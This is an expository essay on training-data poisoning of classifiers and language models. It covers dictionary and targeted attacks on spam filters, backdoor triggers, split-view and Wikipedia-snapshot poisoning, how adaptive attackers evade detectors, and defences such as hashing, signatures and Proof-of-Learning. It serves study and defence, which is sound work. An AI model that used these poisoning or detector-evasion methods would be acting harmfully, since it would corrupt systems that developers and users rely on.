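# Training data integrity and the reliability of classifiers under manipulation

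## Classifiers and the ways their training data can be manipulated

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. For example, a spam filter sends each incoming message to the inbox or the junk folder. It learns its sorting rule from examples, which are old messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, so anyone who can change the examples can change the rule. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for deliberately changing, adding or removing training examples to alter the model (the trained program) that learns from them. A dataset has training data integrity when nobody has altered it, or what a model learns from it, without authorization.

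### How a spam filter learns

SpamBayes, an open-source filter from the 2000s, is simple enough to follow by hand. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out its method in 2008 before attacking it. The filter splits each message into words and gives every word w a spam score:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages the filter has learned from, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. A word scores 1 if it occurs only in spam and 0 if it occurs only in legitimate mail. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because two or three occurrences are weak evidence. It then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message, at most 150, into one number between 0 and 1. The filter labels the message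 legitimate if this number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

The messages behind those counts form the training set. A careful developer holds back two more batches of labelled mail, a validation set and a test set. The developer uses the validation set to adjust settings such as the two cut-offs, and uses the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the filter will do on new mail. Each batch can reveal errors only on the kinds of messages it contains, and some attackers exploit this limit.

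SpamBayes represents a message as the set of words in it. Most recent work instead uses neural networks, which pass an input through successive layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The list that represents an input gives its position in a feature space, where similar inputs lie close together, so two invoices can be neighbours even if they share few words. The network classifies inputs using boundaries in this space. Poisoning moves these boundaries, sometimes across much of the space and sometimes only around one small region.

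### Poisoning, evasion and honest mistakes

Most spammers never touch the training data. They use evasion, which means altering a message until a trained filter lets it through. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments, and who filled a hidden first one with the names of reputable websites. Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the filter itself by manipulating the training data, so it also affects how the filter treats messages the attacker didn't write.

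Honest mistakes also put wrong labels into a training set, as when people click the wrong button or disagree about what counts as spam. These people don't pick the errors that would do the most damage, but an attacker can try to. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, cites work from 2012 in which randomly chosen label changes did far less damage than the worst possible ones. Finding the worst set is computationally intractable, so attackers settle for approximations. Even so, a filter that copes with random errors in 5% of its labels may fail when an attacker chooses which 5% to change.

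### What the attacker changes

Label flipping changes the labels in the training data but not the inputs. Gmail's users supply labels when they report a message as spam or not spam, and Bursztein writes that advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary in their favor. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 but does not report how much any of them shifted the filter.

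In a clean-label attack, every manipulated example still has a label that a person would call correct. With images, the attacker typically makes changes too faint to see and leaves the label unchanged. Nelson and colleagues used a cruder version against SpamBayes. Their attack messages were unsolicited junk and entered the training set correctly labeled as spam, so a reviewer checking labels would have found nothing to correct.

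Other attackers change the input and label together, for instance by adding a pattern to an image and giving it a false label. Some add new examples, which anyone who can send an email can do to an email filter's training data. Removing examples requires more access. An intruder in a company's mail archive could delete every genuine message from one bank, and the filter would then learn about that bank only from messages impersonating it.

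### What the attacker wants

The least targeted attacks aim to reduce a classifier's overall accuracy. Nelson and colleagues pursued this aim against a spam filter with what they call a dictionary attack, in which each attack message contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. After the filter is trained on these messages as spam, it treats ordinary words as evidence of spam.

The formula above shows why a few messages are enough. In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, a word such as "agenda" that occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam ones has a score of 0.09. Adding 101 spam messages that all contain the word raises its score to 0.68. Those messages make up only 1% of the training set, but they are nearly twice as many as the earlier messages containing the word. The same happens to every other word on the attacker's list. In the experiments, a list of 90,000 common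 words from Usenet discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail at that 1% level. Most users would switch such a filter off and then see all the spam.

A second aim of attackers is to make the classifier err on one chosen input. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from reading a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably contain, such as the rival's name, products and staff. In a test with 300 attack messages, the filter's classification changed for 60% of targets even though the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in each target message. That percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets, but the mechanism is clear. Words included in the attack rose sharply in spam score, while the target's other words fell only slightly.

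The third aim is to plant a backdoor, a learned response that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Suppose a spammer gets thousands of harmless newsletters, all containing the same odd phrase, into the training set as legitimate mail. A filter that learns to treat the phrase as decisive will later pass any spam that includes it. SpamBayes would probably resist this attack because it weighs many words at once. A neural network can learn to let one pattern override everything else, and Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) point out in *BadNets* that such networks are partly meant to give special treatment to some property of an input.

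In one demonstration of a backdoor, researchers trained a network that read American road signs normally but classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it bore a sticker such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. Clean accuracy, the share of unmanipulated test inputs that a model classifies correctly, is therefore a poor indicator of backdoors. Researchers report it together with the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class when the trigger (here, the sticker) is present.

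After planting a backdoor, an attacker must add the trigger to each input they want misclassified, but they can use the backdoor repeatedly. The contractor, who wants an error on only one chosen input, just has to wait for the rival's bid to arrive.

For attacks on general accuracy, Cinà and colleagues give a compact formulation, one optimisation nested inside another:

maximise over δ: L(V, θ*), where θ* minimises the training loss on D ∪ D_p(δ)

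D is the clean training data, D_p(δ) is the attacker's examples after a manipulation δ, and θ* is the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that the victim's training produces. L is the model's error on clean validation examples V. The victim fits the poisoned data as well as possible, and the attacker picks δ so that the resulting model has high error on clean data. Changing δ changes θ*, so an exact search would require retraining the model for each candidate, which is very slow for large networks. Partly for that reason, Cinà and colleagues considered it an open question in 2022 whether a realistic attacker could seriously damage the overall accuracy of a deep neural network.

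### The threat model

The claim that a filter resists poisoning means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can alter, what the attacker knows, and what resources the defender has.

Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited control, who could write any message body but could not forge the headers at will, and whose messages all entered the training set as spam. Gu and colleagues gave the attacker far more control by making it the company that the victim hires to train the model. This company can add examples, alter the learning settings or write the model's parameters by hand. The victim's only safeguard is to measure accuracy on held-out data and reject the model if it falls below an agreed figure. This check would catch general sabotage but not a backdoor. Many real cases fall between these two, such as when an organisation trains its own model on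 data collected from strangers, or downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller dataset of its own).

Attackers also vary widely in what they know. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training method. Cinà and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic but defend it as a worst case that is useful for testing defences. An attacker with less information can train a stand-in model on similar data and develop poisoned examples against it, which often work against the target model too. An adaptive attacker also knows which detector or defence is in use and plans around it.

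The corruption budget is the number or fraction of training examples that the attacker is assumed to be able to change. Its size depends on what is counted. In one dictionary attack, 204 messages made up 2% of the mail but contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original dataset. A budget given only as a percentage can therefore make an attack look harder to detect than it would be in practice.

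Cinà and colleagues ask whether the defender has the training data, a separate clean validation set, control over training, and access to the model's parameters. A defender who downloaded a finished model may have no data to search, and even one who has the data may lack a trusted reference set, a small set of examples independently known to be untampered with.

A defender with plenty of access can still miss an attack if its target is narrow enough. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each suspect message and compares the errors on 50 other messages. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, averaged over five trials, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A simple cut-off therefore caught every dictionary attack message without flagging any non-attack messages. The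 same defence could not identify attack messages aimed at a single future email, because the comparison cannot include an email that has not arrived yet.

### From spam filters to stop signs

Theorists considered hostile training examples well before anyone attacked a working filter. In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li published a bound on the error an adversary can cause by controlling a given fraction of the training set. Practical attacks followed in computer security. Cinà and colleagues date the first to 2006, when several groups showed how to mislead systems that learned to recognise malicious network traffic. The SpamBayes experiments came two years later. Around 2011 and 2012, researchers moved from attacks on particular products to general methods. They first flipped labels, then treated poisoning as the nested optimisation described above.

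According to the same survey's timeline, backdoors and attacks on single chosen inputs first appeared in this literature in 2017. Gu and colleagues attribute the timing to the high cost of training deep networks, which led people to rent the training or start from models that others had published. In both cases, a stranger controls some or all of the training. Their road-sign backdoor partly survived when the network was retrained on Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

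### Who manipulates data now

Spammers have a commercial motive, and Bursztein adds competitors and people seeking revenge, who file false reports to get legitimate content punished. Since the start of 2026, a more public kind of manipulator has appeared, who wants to spoil the text that AI companies collect from the web. These manipulators usually target large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, rather than classifiers in the narrow sense. They can reach these models much as spammers reach a spam filter, because both systems learn from material that strangers supply.

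The best-known campaign, Poison Fountain, began in January. It supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages to lead the programs that gather training text (crawlers, or scrapers) to computer code full of logic errors. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the organisers' website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." They also promise a practically endless supply of poisoned data. It is uncertain whether the campaign does any damage, and Landymore wrote at the launch that it was unclear how many sites would join or how easily AI companies could filter out the material.

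*Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for online forums, has a narrower target. It inserts the hidden links but by default also publishes the standard notice asking crawlers to avoid them, so only crawlers that ignore the notice should collect the poisoned text. Its developer says without qualification that a model trained on this text will perform worse, but this is a prediction about someone else's training run and assumes that the text survives filtering.

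Two reported successes at poisoning AI systems do not show that training data was poisoned. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August, and that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his personal website and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. A search summary draws on pages it has just retrieved, and one day is very little time for a company to collect a page, train a model on it and release the result. The chatbots more likely looked the page up when someone asked. That is a real weakness, but the models' parameters probably did not change.

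Evidence that planted text reaches training data is a little firmer. DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The auditors found material from Pravda and Glassbridge, which the lab classes as state-adjacent propaganda, and signs that language models had absorbed some of it. The material's presence in the archive shows that planted text can reach training data this way, but it does not establish how much any model's answers changed or whether the publishers had AI training in mind.

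Some people poison data to protect their own work. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures almost invisibly, so that image generators learn badly from them. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* compares the practice with older forms of workplace sabotage and notes that its legal status is unclear. It also claims that 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of any size, but the experiment behind this claim only tested models of up to 13 billion parameters.

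According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, large AI companies' systems are hard to poison because the companies filter and review their data before training. The article describes a greater danger to systems at hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from much narrower datasets with fewer security checks. The same number of bad examples also makes up a larger share of a smaller dataset.

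## What it means for a training dataset to be trustworthy

If a company sells a hospital labelled chest X-rays for training a classifier and says the data have integrity, it could mean that the files are unaltered since a stated time, that the scans and labels come from the clinics named on them, or that training on them will produce the same model as unmanipulated data would have. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true of a dataset when another is false.

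### Files, sources and what the model learns

Computer security specialists mostly use "integrity" to mean that files have not been altered without authorization. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *data integrity*, requires that nobody has made such changes since the data were created, transmitted or stored. This definition does not cover anything that happened before then.

Developers usually check files with a hash, a short code computed from a file's bytes that changes if the bytes do. *Modelstamp* (2026) writes the recorded hash of the original file A as d = H(A), and the hash of a later copy A′ as d′ = H(A′). If d′ ≠ d, either the file or the recorded hash has changed. If they match, the copy is the file whose hash was recorded, but the match doesn't show who recorded it. An intruder who can replace both the file and its recorded hash can make them match.

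Showing where data came from requires different evidence from showing that it is unchanged. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives the example of a patient, Alice, who downloads her health record from a hospital's website and uploads it to a company training a diagnostic model. The company can hash the record on arrival and confirm years later that it is unchanged, but it cannot tell whether Alice edited the record before uploading it or made it up, unless the hospital has signed it digitally or some other mechanism proves that it came through the hospital's website.

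The claim about learning is the hardest to check because it compares the trained model with the model that honest data would have produced, which usually doesn't exist. Training also involves random choices, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. "The same model" can therefore only mean one whose behaviour falls within that ordinary variation.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) already separated "data integrity", the constancy of data values, from "source integrity", which depends on the trustworthiness of the sources and of the handling. It had no term for the effect on a trained model. Some recent work blurs the distinction between the two kinds of integrity. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for signed records of an AI system's components, lists hash checks under "data poisoning detection". Hash checks can detect changes an attacker makes to files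 after the hashes are recorded, but they cannot detect poisoned data that was already there.

### Three cases that separate them

Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its articles twice a month, and many developers train language models on it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that the snapshot programs copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore estimate when an article would be copied, usually to within half an hour, and vandalise it shortly before. Editors might soon undo the change, but the snapshot would keep it. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected edit limits and bans to keep a real attack below that. A model trained on such a snapshot could learn what the attacker planted, even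 though the text came from Wikipedia and the file would pass a hash check.

A hash check can also reject harmless data. When a website compresses its photographs again to save space, the bytes change but the pictures look the same, so the check fails even though a classifier would learn much the same from them. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images, with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on a match would have thrown away 1.8 million images, most of them presumably harmless. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the same problem with text, where a small change of wording gives a very different hash even if the meaning is identical.

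Re-encoding may not count as unauthorized either, because the website's owner has the right to compress the photographs. Someone who buys the site's lapsed domain name may have the same right to post new pictures, including poisoned ones.

In the remaining case, a radiologist labelling X-rays honestly mistakes a faint pneumonia for a healthy lung. Nobody has altered the file, the label comes from the radiologist it names, and the model is the one that honest labelling produced. The dataset has integrity in all three senses even though the label is wrong. Shirey has a separate term for this kind of accuracy, "correctness integrity", but advises writers to define it if they use it, because it is neither well known nor precise. Most people who work with data would call the mislabelled X-ray a quality problem.

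### Quality and representativeness

Some definitions of integrity include quality. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define training data integrity as freedom from unauthorized or secret modifications, but add that the data should be high-quality and free from poisoning. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly with agencies in four countries, quotes an official definition that requires data to follow "all business rules" about how they relate to other data. Under that definition, a clerk who links an X-ray to the wrong patient number causes an integrity failure.

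Defining "trustworthy" to cover everything that should be right about a dataset suits a manager who wants a single term. The definition is less useful to someone looking for tampering, because a check for ordinary mistakes may reveal little about deliberate ones. According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), basic quality checks miss poisoned examples because attackers craft them to survive training and produce a backdoor. A dataset's tidiness doesn't establish whether someone has tampered with it. The remedies also differ, since a hospital that finds honest mistakes can relabel the scans, but one that finds tampering also has to work out who had access and what else they changed.

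Representativeness is a separate matter, and concerns whether the examples resemble the cases the classifier will be used on. X-rays taken only from adults at one clinic could be intact and perfectly labelled, and still be a poor basis for diagnosing children elsewhere. No search for tampering would find this fault, because it comes from which patients the clinic treated.

### Does intact data make a classifier reliable?

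It is tempting to reason that if nobody has tampered with the data, the classifier can be trusted. Written out in full, the argument needs more than that:

1. Nobody has tampered with the training data.
2. The data resemble the inputs that the classifier will meet in use.
3. The training code does what its operator claims.
4. The learner generalises, so the rule it finds also works on examples it has not seen.
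5. Therefore the classifier is reliable.

People who make the argument tend to state only the first line and the last.

Training data that suits a classifier's use at first can stop suiting it later. A spam filter trained on an untouched archive gets worse as spammers change their wording. The NSA calls such changes data drift. Its rule of thumb is that gradual changes in performance suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest poisoning. This rule is weak because drift can probably be abrupt too, as when a data field switches from miles to kilometres, which is one of the NSA's own examples. The rule can also miss a backdoor, which may cause no visible change until somebody uses it.

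Most integrity tools validate the data rather than the training process, according to *SciCheck* (2026). Yet a hired trainer like the one in Gu and colleagues' scenario could add poisoned examples to a customer's flawless dataset, and a record of the dataset's origin would not expose this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes records of which datasets were eligible for training from proofs of which batches the trainer used.

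One way to obtain such evidence is Proof-of-Learning. The trainer saves intermediate versions of the model along with the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the steps and compares the results. But *SciCheck* cites later work in which attackers constructed logs that passed this check with less computation than honest training requires. Banerjee and Aarne add that training runs are hard to reproduce exactly, so an auditor who gets a different model may struggle to rule out manipulation.

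Generalisation can fail even when the data is perfect and nobody has tampered with the code. A spam filter that memorised every training message and classed all other mail as legitimate would make no mistakes on its training set but would let through every new spam message. Neural networks rarely fail so completely, but the NSA warns that accidental duplicates can push them in this direction by giving some examples too much weight. A classifier can also learn shortcuts from unmanipulated data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that pasting a tennis ball into a photograph can make an ordinary image classifier label the image "tennis ball".

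Intact data therefore rule out only one cause of failure. A developer can investigate drift and poor generalisation by testing the classifier on fresh, independently labelled examples from where it will be used. Malicious training code is harder to rule out this way because it can plant a backdoor that those examples never trigger.

### Does good performance show that the data were intact?

The reverse inference starts from the classifier. If it performs well, the argument goes, nobody can have damaged its training data. The road-sign backdoor, which barely changed accuracy on ordinary images, is already a counterexample, and Khaddaj and colleagues build this property into their definition of a backdoor attack. They write Perf(S → S′) for the average performance, on a set of examples S′, of a model trained on S. The attacker leaves most of the clean training set unchanged (S_C) and replaces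 the rest with poisoned examples P. A successful backdoor has to meet two conditions:

Perf(S_C ∪ P → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′)

Perf(S_C ∪ P → τ(S′)) is high

Here τ adds the trigger to each example and sets its label to the attacker's chosen answer. Because of the first condition, a backdoored model is almost as likely as a clean one to score well on clean accuracy.

A cruder attack can also go undetected in testing if the developer takes the test set from the same manipulated collection. Suppose an attacker relabels every message from one sender as legitimate before the developer splits the archive into training and test sets. The test will then count the filter as correct when it lets this sender's spam through.

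Tampering doesn't always work, so a model without a working backdoor may still have been trained on tampered data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes experiments on adapters, small sets of extra parameters that modify a language model. One adapter was trained on data with 5 poisoned examples and another on clean data. The researchers tried 21 phrases on each, including the real trigger, and in both cases the most effective phrase produced the attacker's result only 2% of the time. With 15 poisoned examples the figure was 28%, and with 25 it was 100%. The adapter trained on 5 poisoned examples had no working backdoor, but someone had still tampered with its data and might try again with more examples.

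### Why the verdict is a probability

Other tests distinguish clean datasets from manipulated ones better than clean accuracy does, but they also produce errors. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* reports one detector's results on the 50,000 clean training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The detector relies on a trained network, which the researchers trained five times from different random starting points. In three runs it flagged nothing. In the other two it wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

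Since both clean and poisoned datasets can fail a test, a failed test only changes the probability of poisoning. How far it changes depends partly on how common poisoning was to begin with. Suppose that 1% of datasets are poisoned, and that a test catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 datasets, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
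| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

The probability that a flagged dataset is poisoned is 95/1,085, or about 8.8%. For a dataset that passed, it is 5/8,915, or about 0.06%. The first figure is low because clean datasets are so much more common that the tenth of them flagged by mistake far outnumber the poisoned ones flagged correctly. Many people expect it to be near 95%, which is the probability that a poisoned dataset is flagged.

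Security analysts call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected. They later traced the excess to the rarity of real attacks.

An 8.8% chance of poisoning is almost nine times the starting figure. That easily justifies a closer look at the dataset, but would rarely justify throwing it away. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal. If the test wrongly flagged only 1% of clean datasets, a flagged dataset would have a 49% chance of being poisoned.

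The 1% starting figure is an assumption, and nobody has good data on the true rate. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Banerjee and Aarne report one from 2025, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training. A few known cases aren't enough to estimate a rate, and the rate surely differs between scans from a hospital's own machines and files uploaded by strangers. If 20% of datasets from some source were poisoned, a dataset flagged by the same test would have a 70% chance of being poisoned, and one that passed would have a 1.4% chance.

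### If the attacker knows the test

The 95% catch rate applies only to the attacks it was measured on. An adaptive attacker who has a copy of the test can run it privately on poisoned data and release only a version that passes. The test will still flag 10% of clean datasets, because their owners are not trying to evade it.

If the catch rate fell to 10%, flagged and passed datasets would each have a 1% chance of being poisoned, so the test would be useless. If it fell to 2%, a flagged dataset would have a 0.2% chance of being poisoned and a passed one a 1.1% chance, so failing the test would be weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

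Catch rates do fall this far when the attack changes. *RPP* (2026) compares detectors by the share of individual examples, rather than whole datasets, that they flag. One detector caught 97.8% of the poisoned examples in a BadNets attack, the kind Gu and colleagues introduced, and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean ones. Against another attack, Narcissus, it caught 9.3% of the poisoned examples and flagged 26.7% of the clean ones. Deleting the flagged examples in the second case would have slightly raised the proportion of poisoned examples in the remaining data.

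Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the details of data filters secret, so that attackers cannot refine their poisoned examples to evade them. Secrecy probably does make an attack harder, but a defender can seldom be sure that the details are still secret. Evading a filter may also force an attacker to use fewer or weaker poisoned examples, which would limit the damage. A defender who wants to rely on this limit has to measure it by attacking the filter with full knowledge of how it works.

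## What records of origin and file checks can show

A detector searches the examples for something unusual, so an attacker who knows the detector can make poisoned examples look ordinary. Records of origin show who supplied and handled the data, and file checks show whether the bytes have changed since. Neither depends on an example looking unusual, so even a perfectly disguised poisoned image fails the check if its file no longer matches the recorded hash.

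### Sealing a dataset

A company might collect 50,000 chest X-rays from 20 clinics and sell them, with labels, to a hospital. The company can hash every example with a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, which always outputs 256 bits, so that the hospital can check the delivery. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. Some older functions, such as MD5, are no longer safe because researchers learned to construct pairs of different files with the same hash. A dishonest supplier could show an inspector one file from such a pair and ship the other.

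The company then joins the 50,000 hashes in a fixed order and hashes the result:

h_i = H(x_i ‖ y_i)

D = H(h_1 ‖ h_2 ‖ … ‖ h_n)

Here x_i is a scan, y_i is its label, and ‖ means placing one piece of data after another. The hospital repeats the calculation on the data it receives. If anyone altered, added or deleted an example after the company computed D, the hospital gets a different value and can locate the change by comparing the individual hashes.

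The company has to hash the labels as well as the scans. If it hashed only the scans, an intruder could change "pneumonia" to "healthy" throughout the label file and every check would still pass. Carlini and colleagues found the opposite omission in one version of LAION-5B, a list of about five billion links to captioned web images. Its hashes covered each web address and caption but not the image at that address, so a replaced image would go undetected.

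A matching hash does not show who computed it, a problem that a digital signature partly solves. The company keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from D, and the hospital uses the public key to check that the signature matches this exact D. The hospital also needs to know that the public key is really the company's. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, can confirm this in a signed statement. The NSA recommends using trusted authorities and newer signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

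A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed this version of the data. That person may have stolen the key, or may be an employee who poisoned the dataset before signing it. An intruder who cannot forge signatures could still deliver an older version with its valid signature, unless the signature also covers a version number and the recipient checks it.

Between the clinic and the hospital, the scans pass through several hands. One person removes patients' names, another crops the images, and a radiologist labels them. A chain-of-custody record has an entry e_i for each step, giving the hash of the data before and after, the operation, the person and the time. Each entry is linked to the previous one:

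c_i = H(e_i ‖ c_(i−1))

If each entry in a data log includes a hash computed from that entry and the previous hash, rewriting an old entry changes every later hash. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can then detect the change. If nobody outside the company that keeps the log has a copy, the company can rebuild the whole chain without being detected. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only database of this kind, with a new entry for every permanent change to the data, even resizing or cropping an image. It also advises trainers to check the database's certificate before each training run, and to abort the run and audit the data if the check fails.

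An auditor can verify some entries by repeating the work. The same cropping program applied to the same scan should produce the same output hash, so the auditor would detect a crop that also added a trigger. An auditor can't repeat labelling in this way. An entry that a radiologist marked a scan healthy proves, at most, that someone using her key entered that label. The chain also doesn't show what happened to a scan before its first entry.

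### When a web address changes hands

The X-ray company delivers files, but many large image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions. Their publishers avoid distributing the pictures because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user downloads them separately, sometimes years later. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues described how an attacker could exploit this delay, and called the method split-view poisoning. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy one and serve new pictures to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. The buyer cannot change the captions, which are in the published list.

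The researchers measured how much of ten collections was vulnerable to this attack. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for less than $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of that collection or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs from 2014. Older collections generally link to more expired domains, but new ones link to some too. On the day COYO-700M appeared in August 2022, expired domains available for under $1,000 hosted 0.1% of its images. Its creators had spent nearly a year collecting the images, and some domains expired in that time.

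People were still downloading these lists. The researchers bought six expired domains for each collection, returned an error message instead of a picture, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, which might mean someone had already tried the attack. They found one in Conceptual Captions, and it was serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but at least 175 million of its images had changed in some way, and they could examine only a sample of the domains.

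The researchers tested whether so small a share could do harm by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose images whose captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost $1,000 altogether. A model trained on this copy gave a targeted image the attacker's chosen label in 60% of cases, a rough figure because it comes from one model and ten target classes. A variant of the attack meant to get a chosen image classified as sexually explicit succeeded more than 90% of the time.

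The proposed remedy is for the publisher to hash every picture when collecting it, and for the user to discard any download whose hash doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning completely, provided the published list is trustworthy. As with Conceptual Captions, however, it also discards harmless pictures that websites have re-encoded or resized. A perceptual hash, which gives similar values for pictures that look alike, would keep many of them, but Carlini and colleagues reject it as a defence because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until it matches the original's perceptual hash.

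### Vandalism timed for a snapshot

Hashes do not stop people from vandalising Wikipedia articles just before a snapshot, an attack that Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison. The median across these editions was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. The programs that make the snapshots copy smaller editions faster and more regularly, so an attacker can better predict when an article will be copied.

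The defence is to require false text to last longer than editors usually take to remove it. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. English-language editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a vandalised article would have about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being copied before they repaired it. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Editors undo about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so about a fifth as much would remain after a day as after five minutes.

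These figures cover only vandalism that somebody eventually undid. They omit false statements too subtle to be noticed, and waiting a day does not remove those. Attackers could also choose neglected articles or use new accounts to restore their edits.

### What dataset publishers have changed

Carlini and colleagues informed the maintainers of all ten image collections. Six collections, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, now publish SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they saw. The check is optional, so it protects only people who turn it on.

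Experience with older collections suggests that many people who download a dataset won't check its hashes. Two face collections, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but when the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per collection checked them. Three large collections that appeared after the researchers first released their findings, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

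The German non-profit LAION replaced its largest collection in August 2024 to remove links to suspected child abuse images. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the new version also lists a hash of each image file next to its address.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem before the 2023 paper came out. In May 2025 the NSA still said the snapshots happened at known times and recommended a random order. That suggests Wikipedia had not adopted a random order by then, although the agency may have been repeating the 2023 findings.

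### Proving which data a model learned from

If the hospital sends its sealed X-rays to an outside trainer, the seal establishes what the hospital sent, but not what the trainer used. Proof-of-Learning, which has a verifier repeat some of the training, addresses this gap. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed it in 2021, partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The verifier starts from saved parameters W_t, follows the trainer's log for the k steps up to the next saved version to obtain W′_(t+k), and accepts the segment if

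distance(W′_(t+k), W_(t+k)) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ must be above zero because different chips round numbers differently, so even honest repetitions of a training run do not match exactly. A forger can exploit this tolerance. The verifier also needs access to the training data and enough computing power to repeat part of the run.

Repeating a sample of the segments works well against a trainer who has faked the whole log, but is much less effective if the trainer did nearly all the work honestly. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the trainer added poisoned examples in five of them. A verifier who repeats 20 segments at random has about a 10% chance of including any of the five. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to repeat about 450. Whether five segments are enough to plant a lasting backdoor depends on the model and the attack. Jia and colleagues proposed checking the segments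 with the largest parameter changes instead of random ones, but a trainer who knows this can try to keep the tampered changes small.

In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud broadened the idea to "proof of training data", their term for any procedure by which a trainer convinces a verifier which data produced a model. One of their checks relies on the fact that neural networks temporarily fit examples they have just been trained on better than examples they have not yet been trained on. If a log lists examples that the trainer never used, the saved model will not show this temporary advantage on them. The check is much less useful for finding a few examples that the trainer left out of the log, because the verifier has no copy of them to test.

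Their procedure also requires the trainer to commit in advance to the seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. A trainer can do harm through those choices without changing the data. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes an attacker who manipulates them to make a model less accurate on particular classes.

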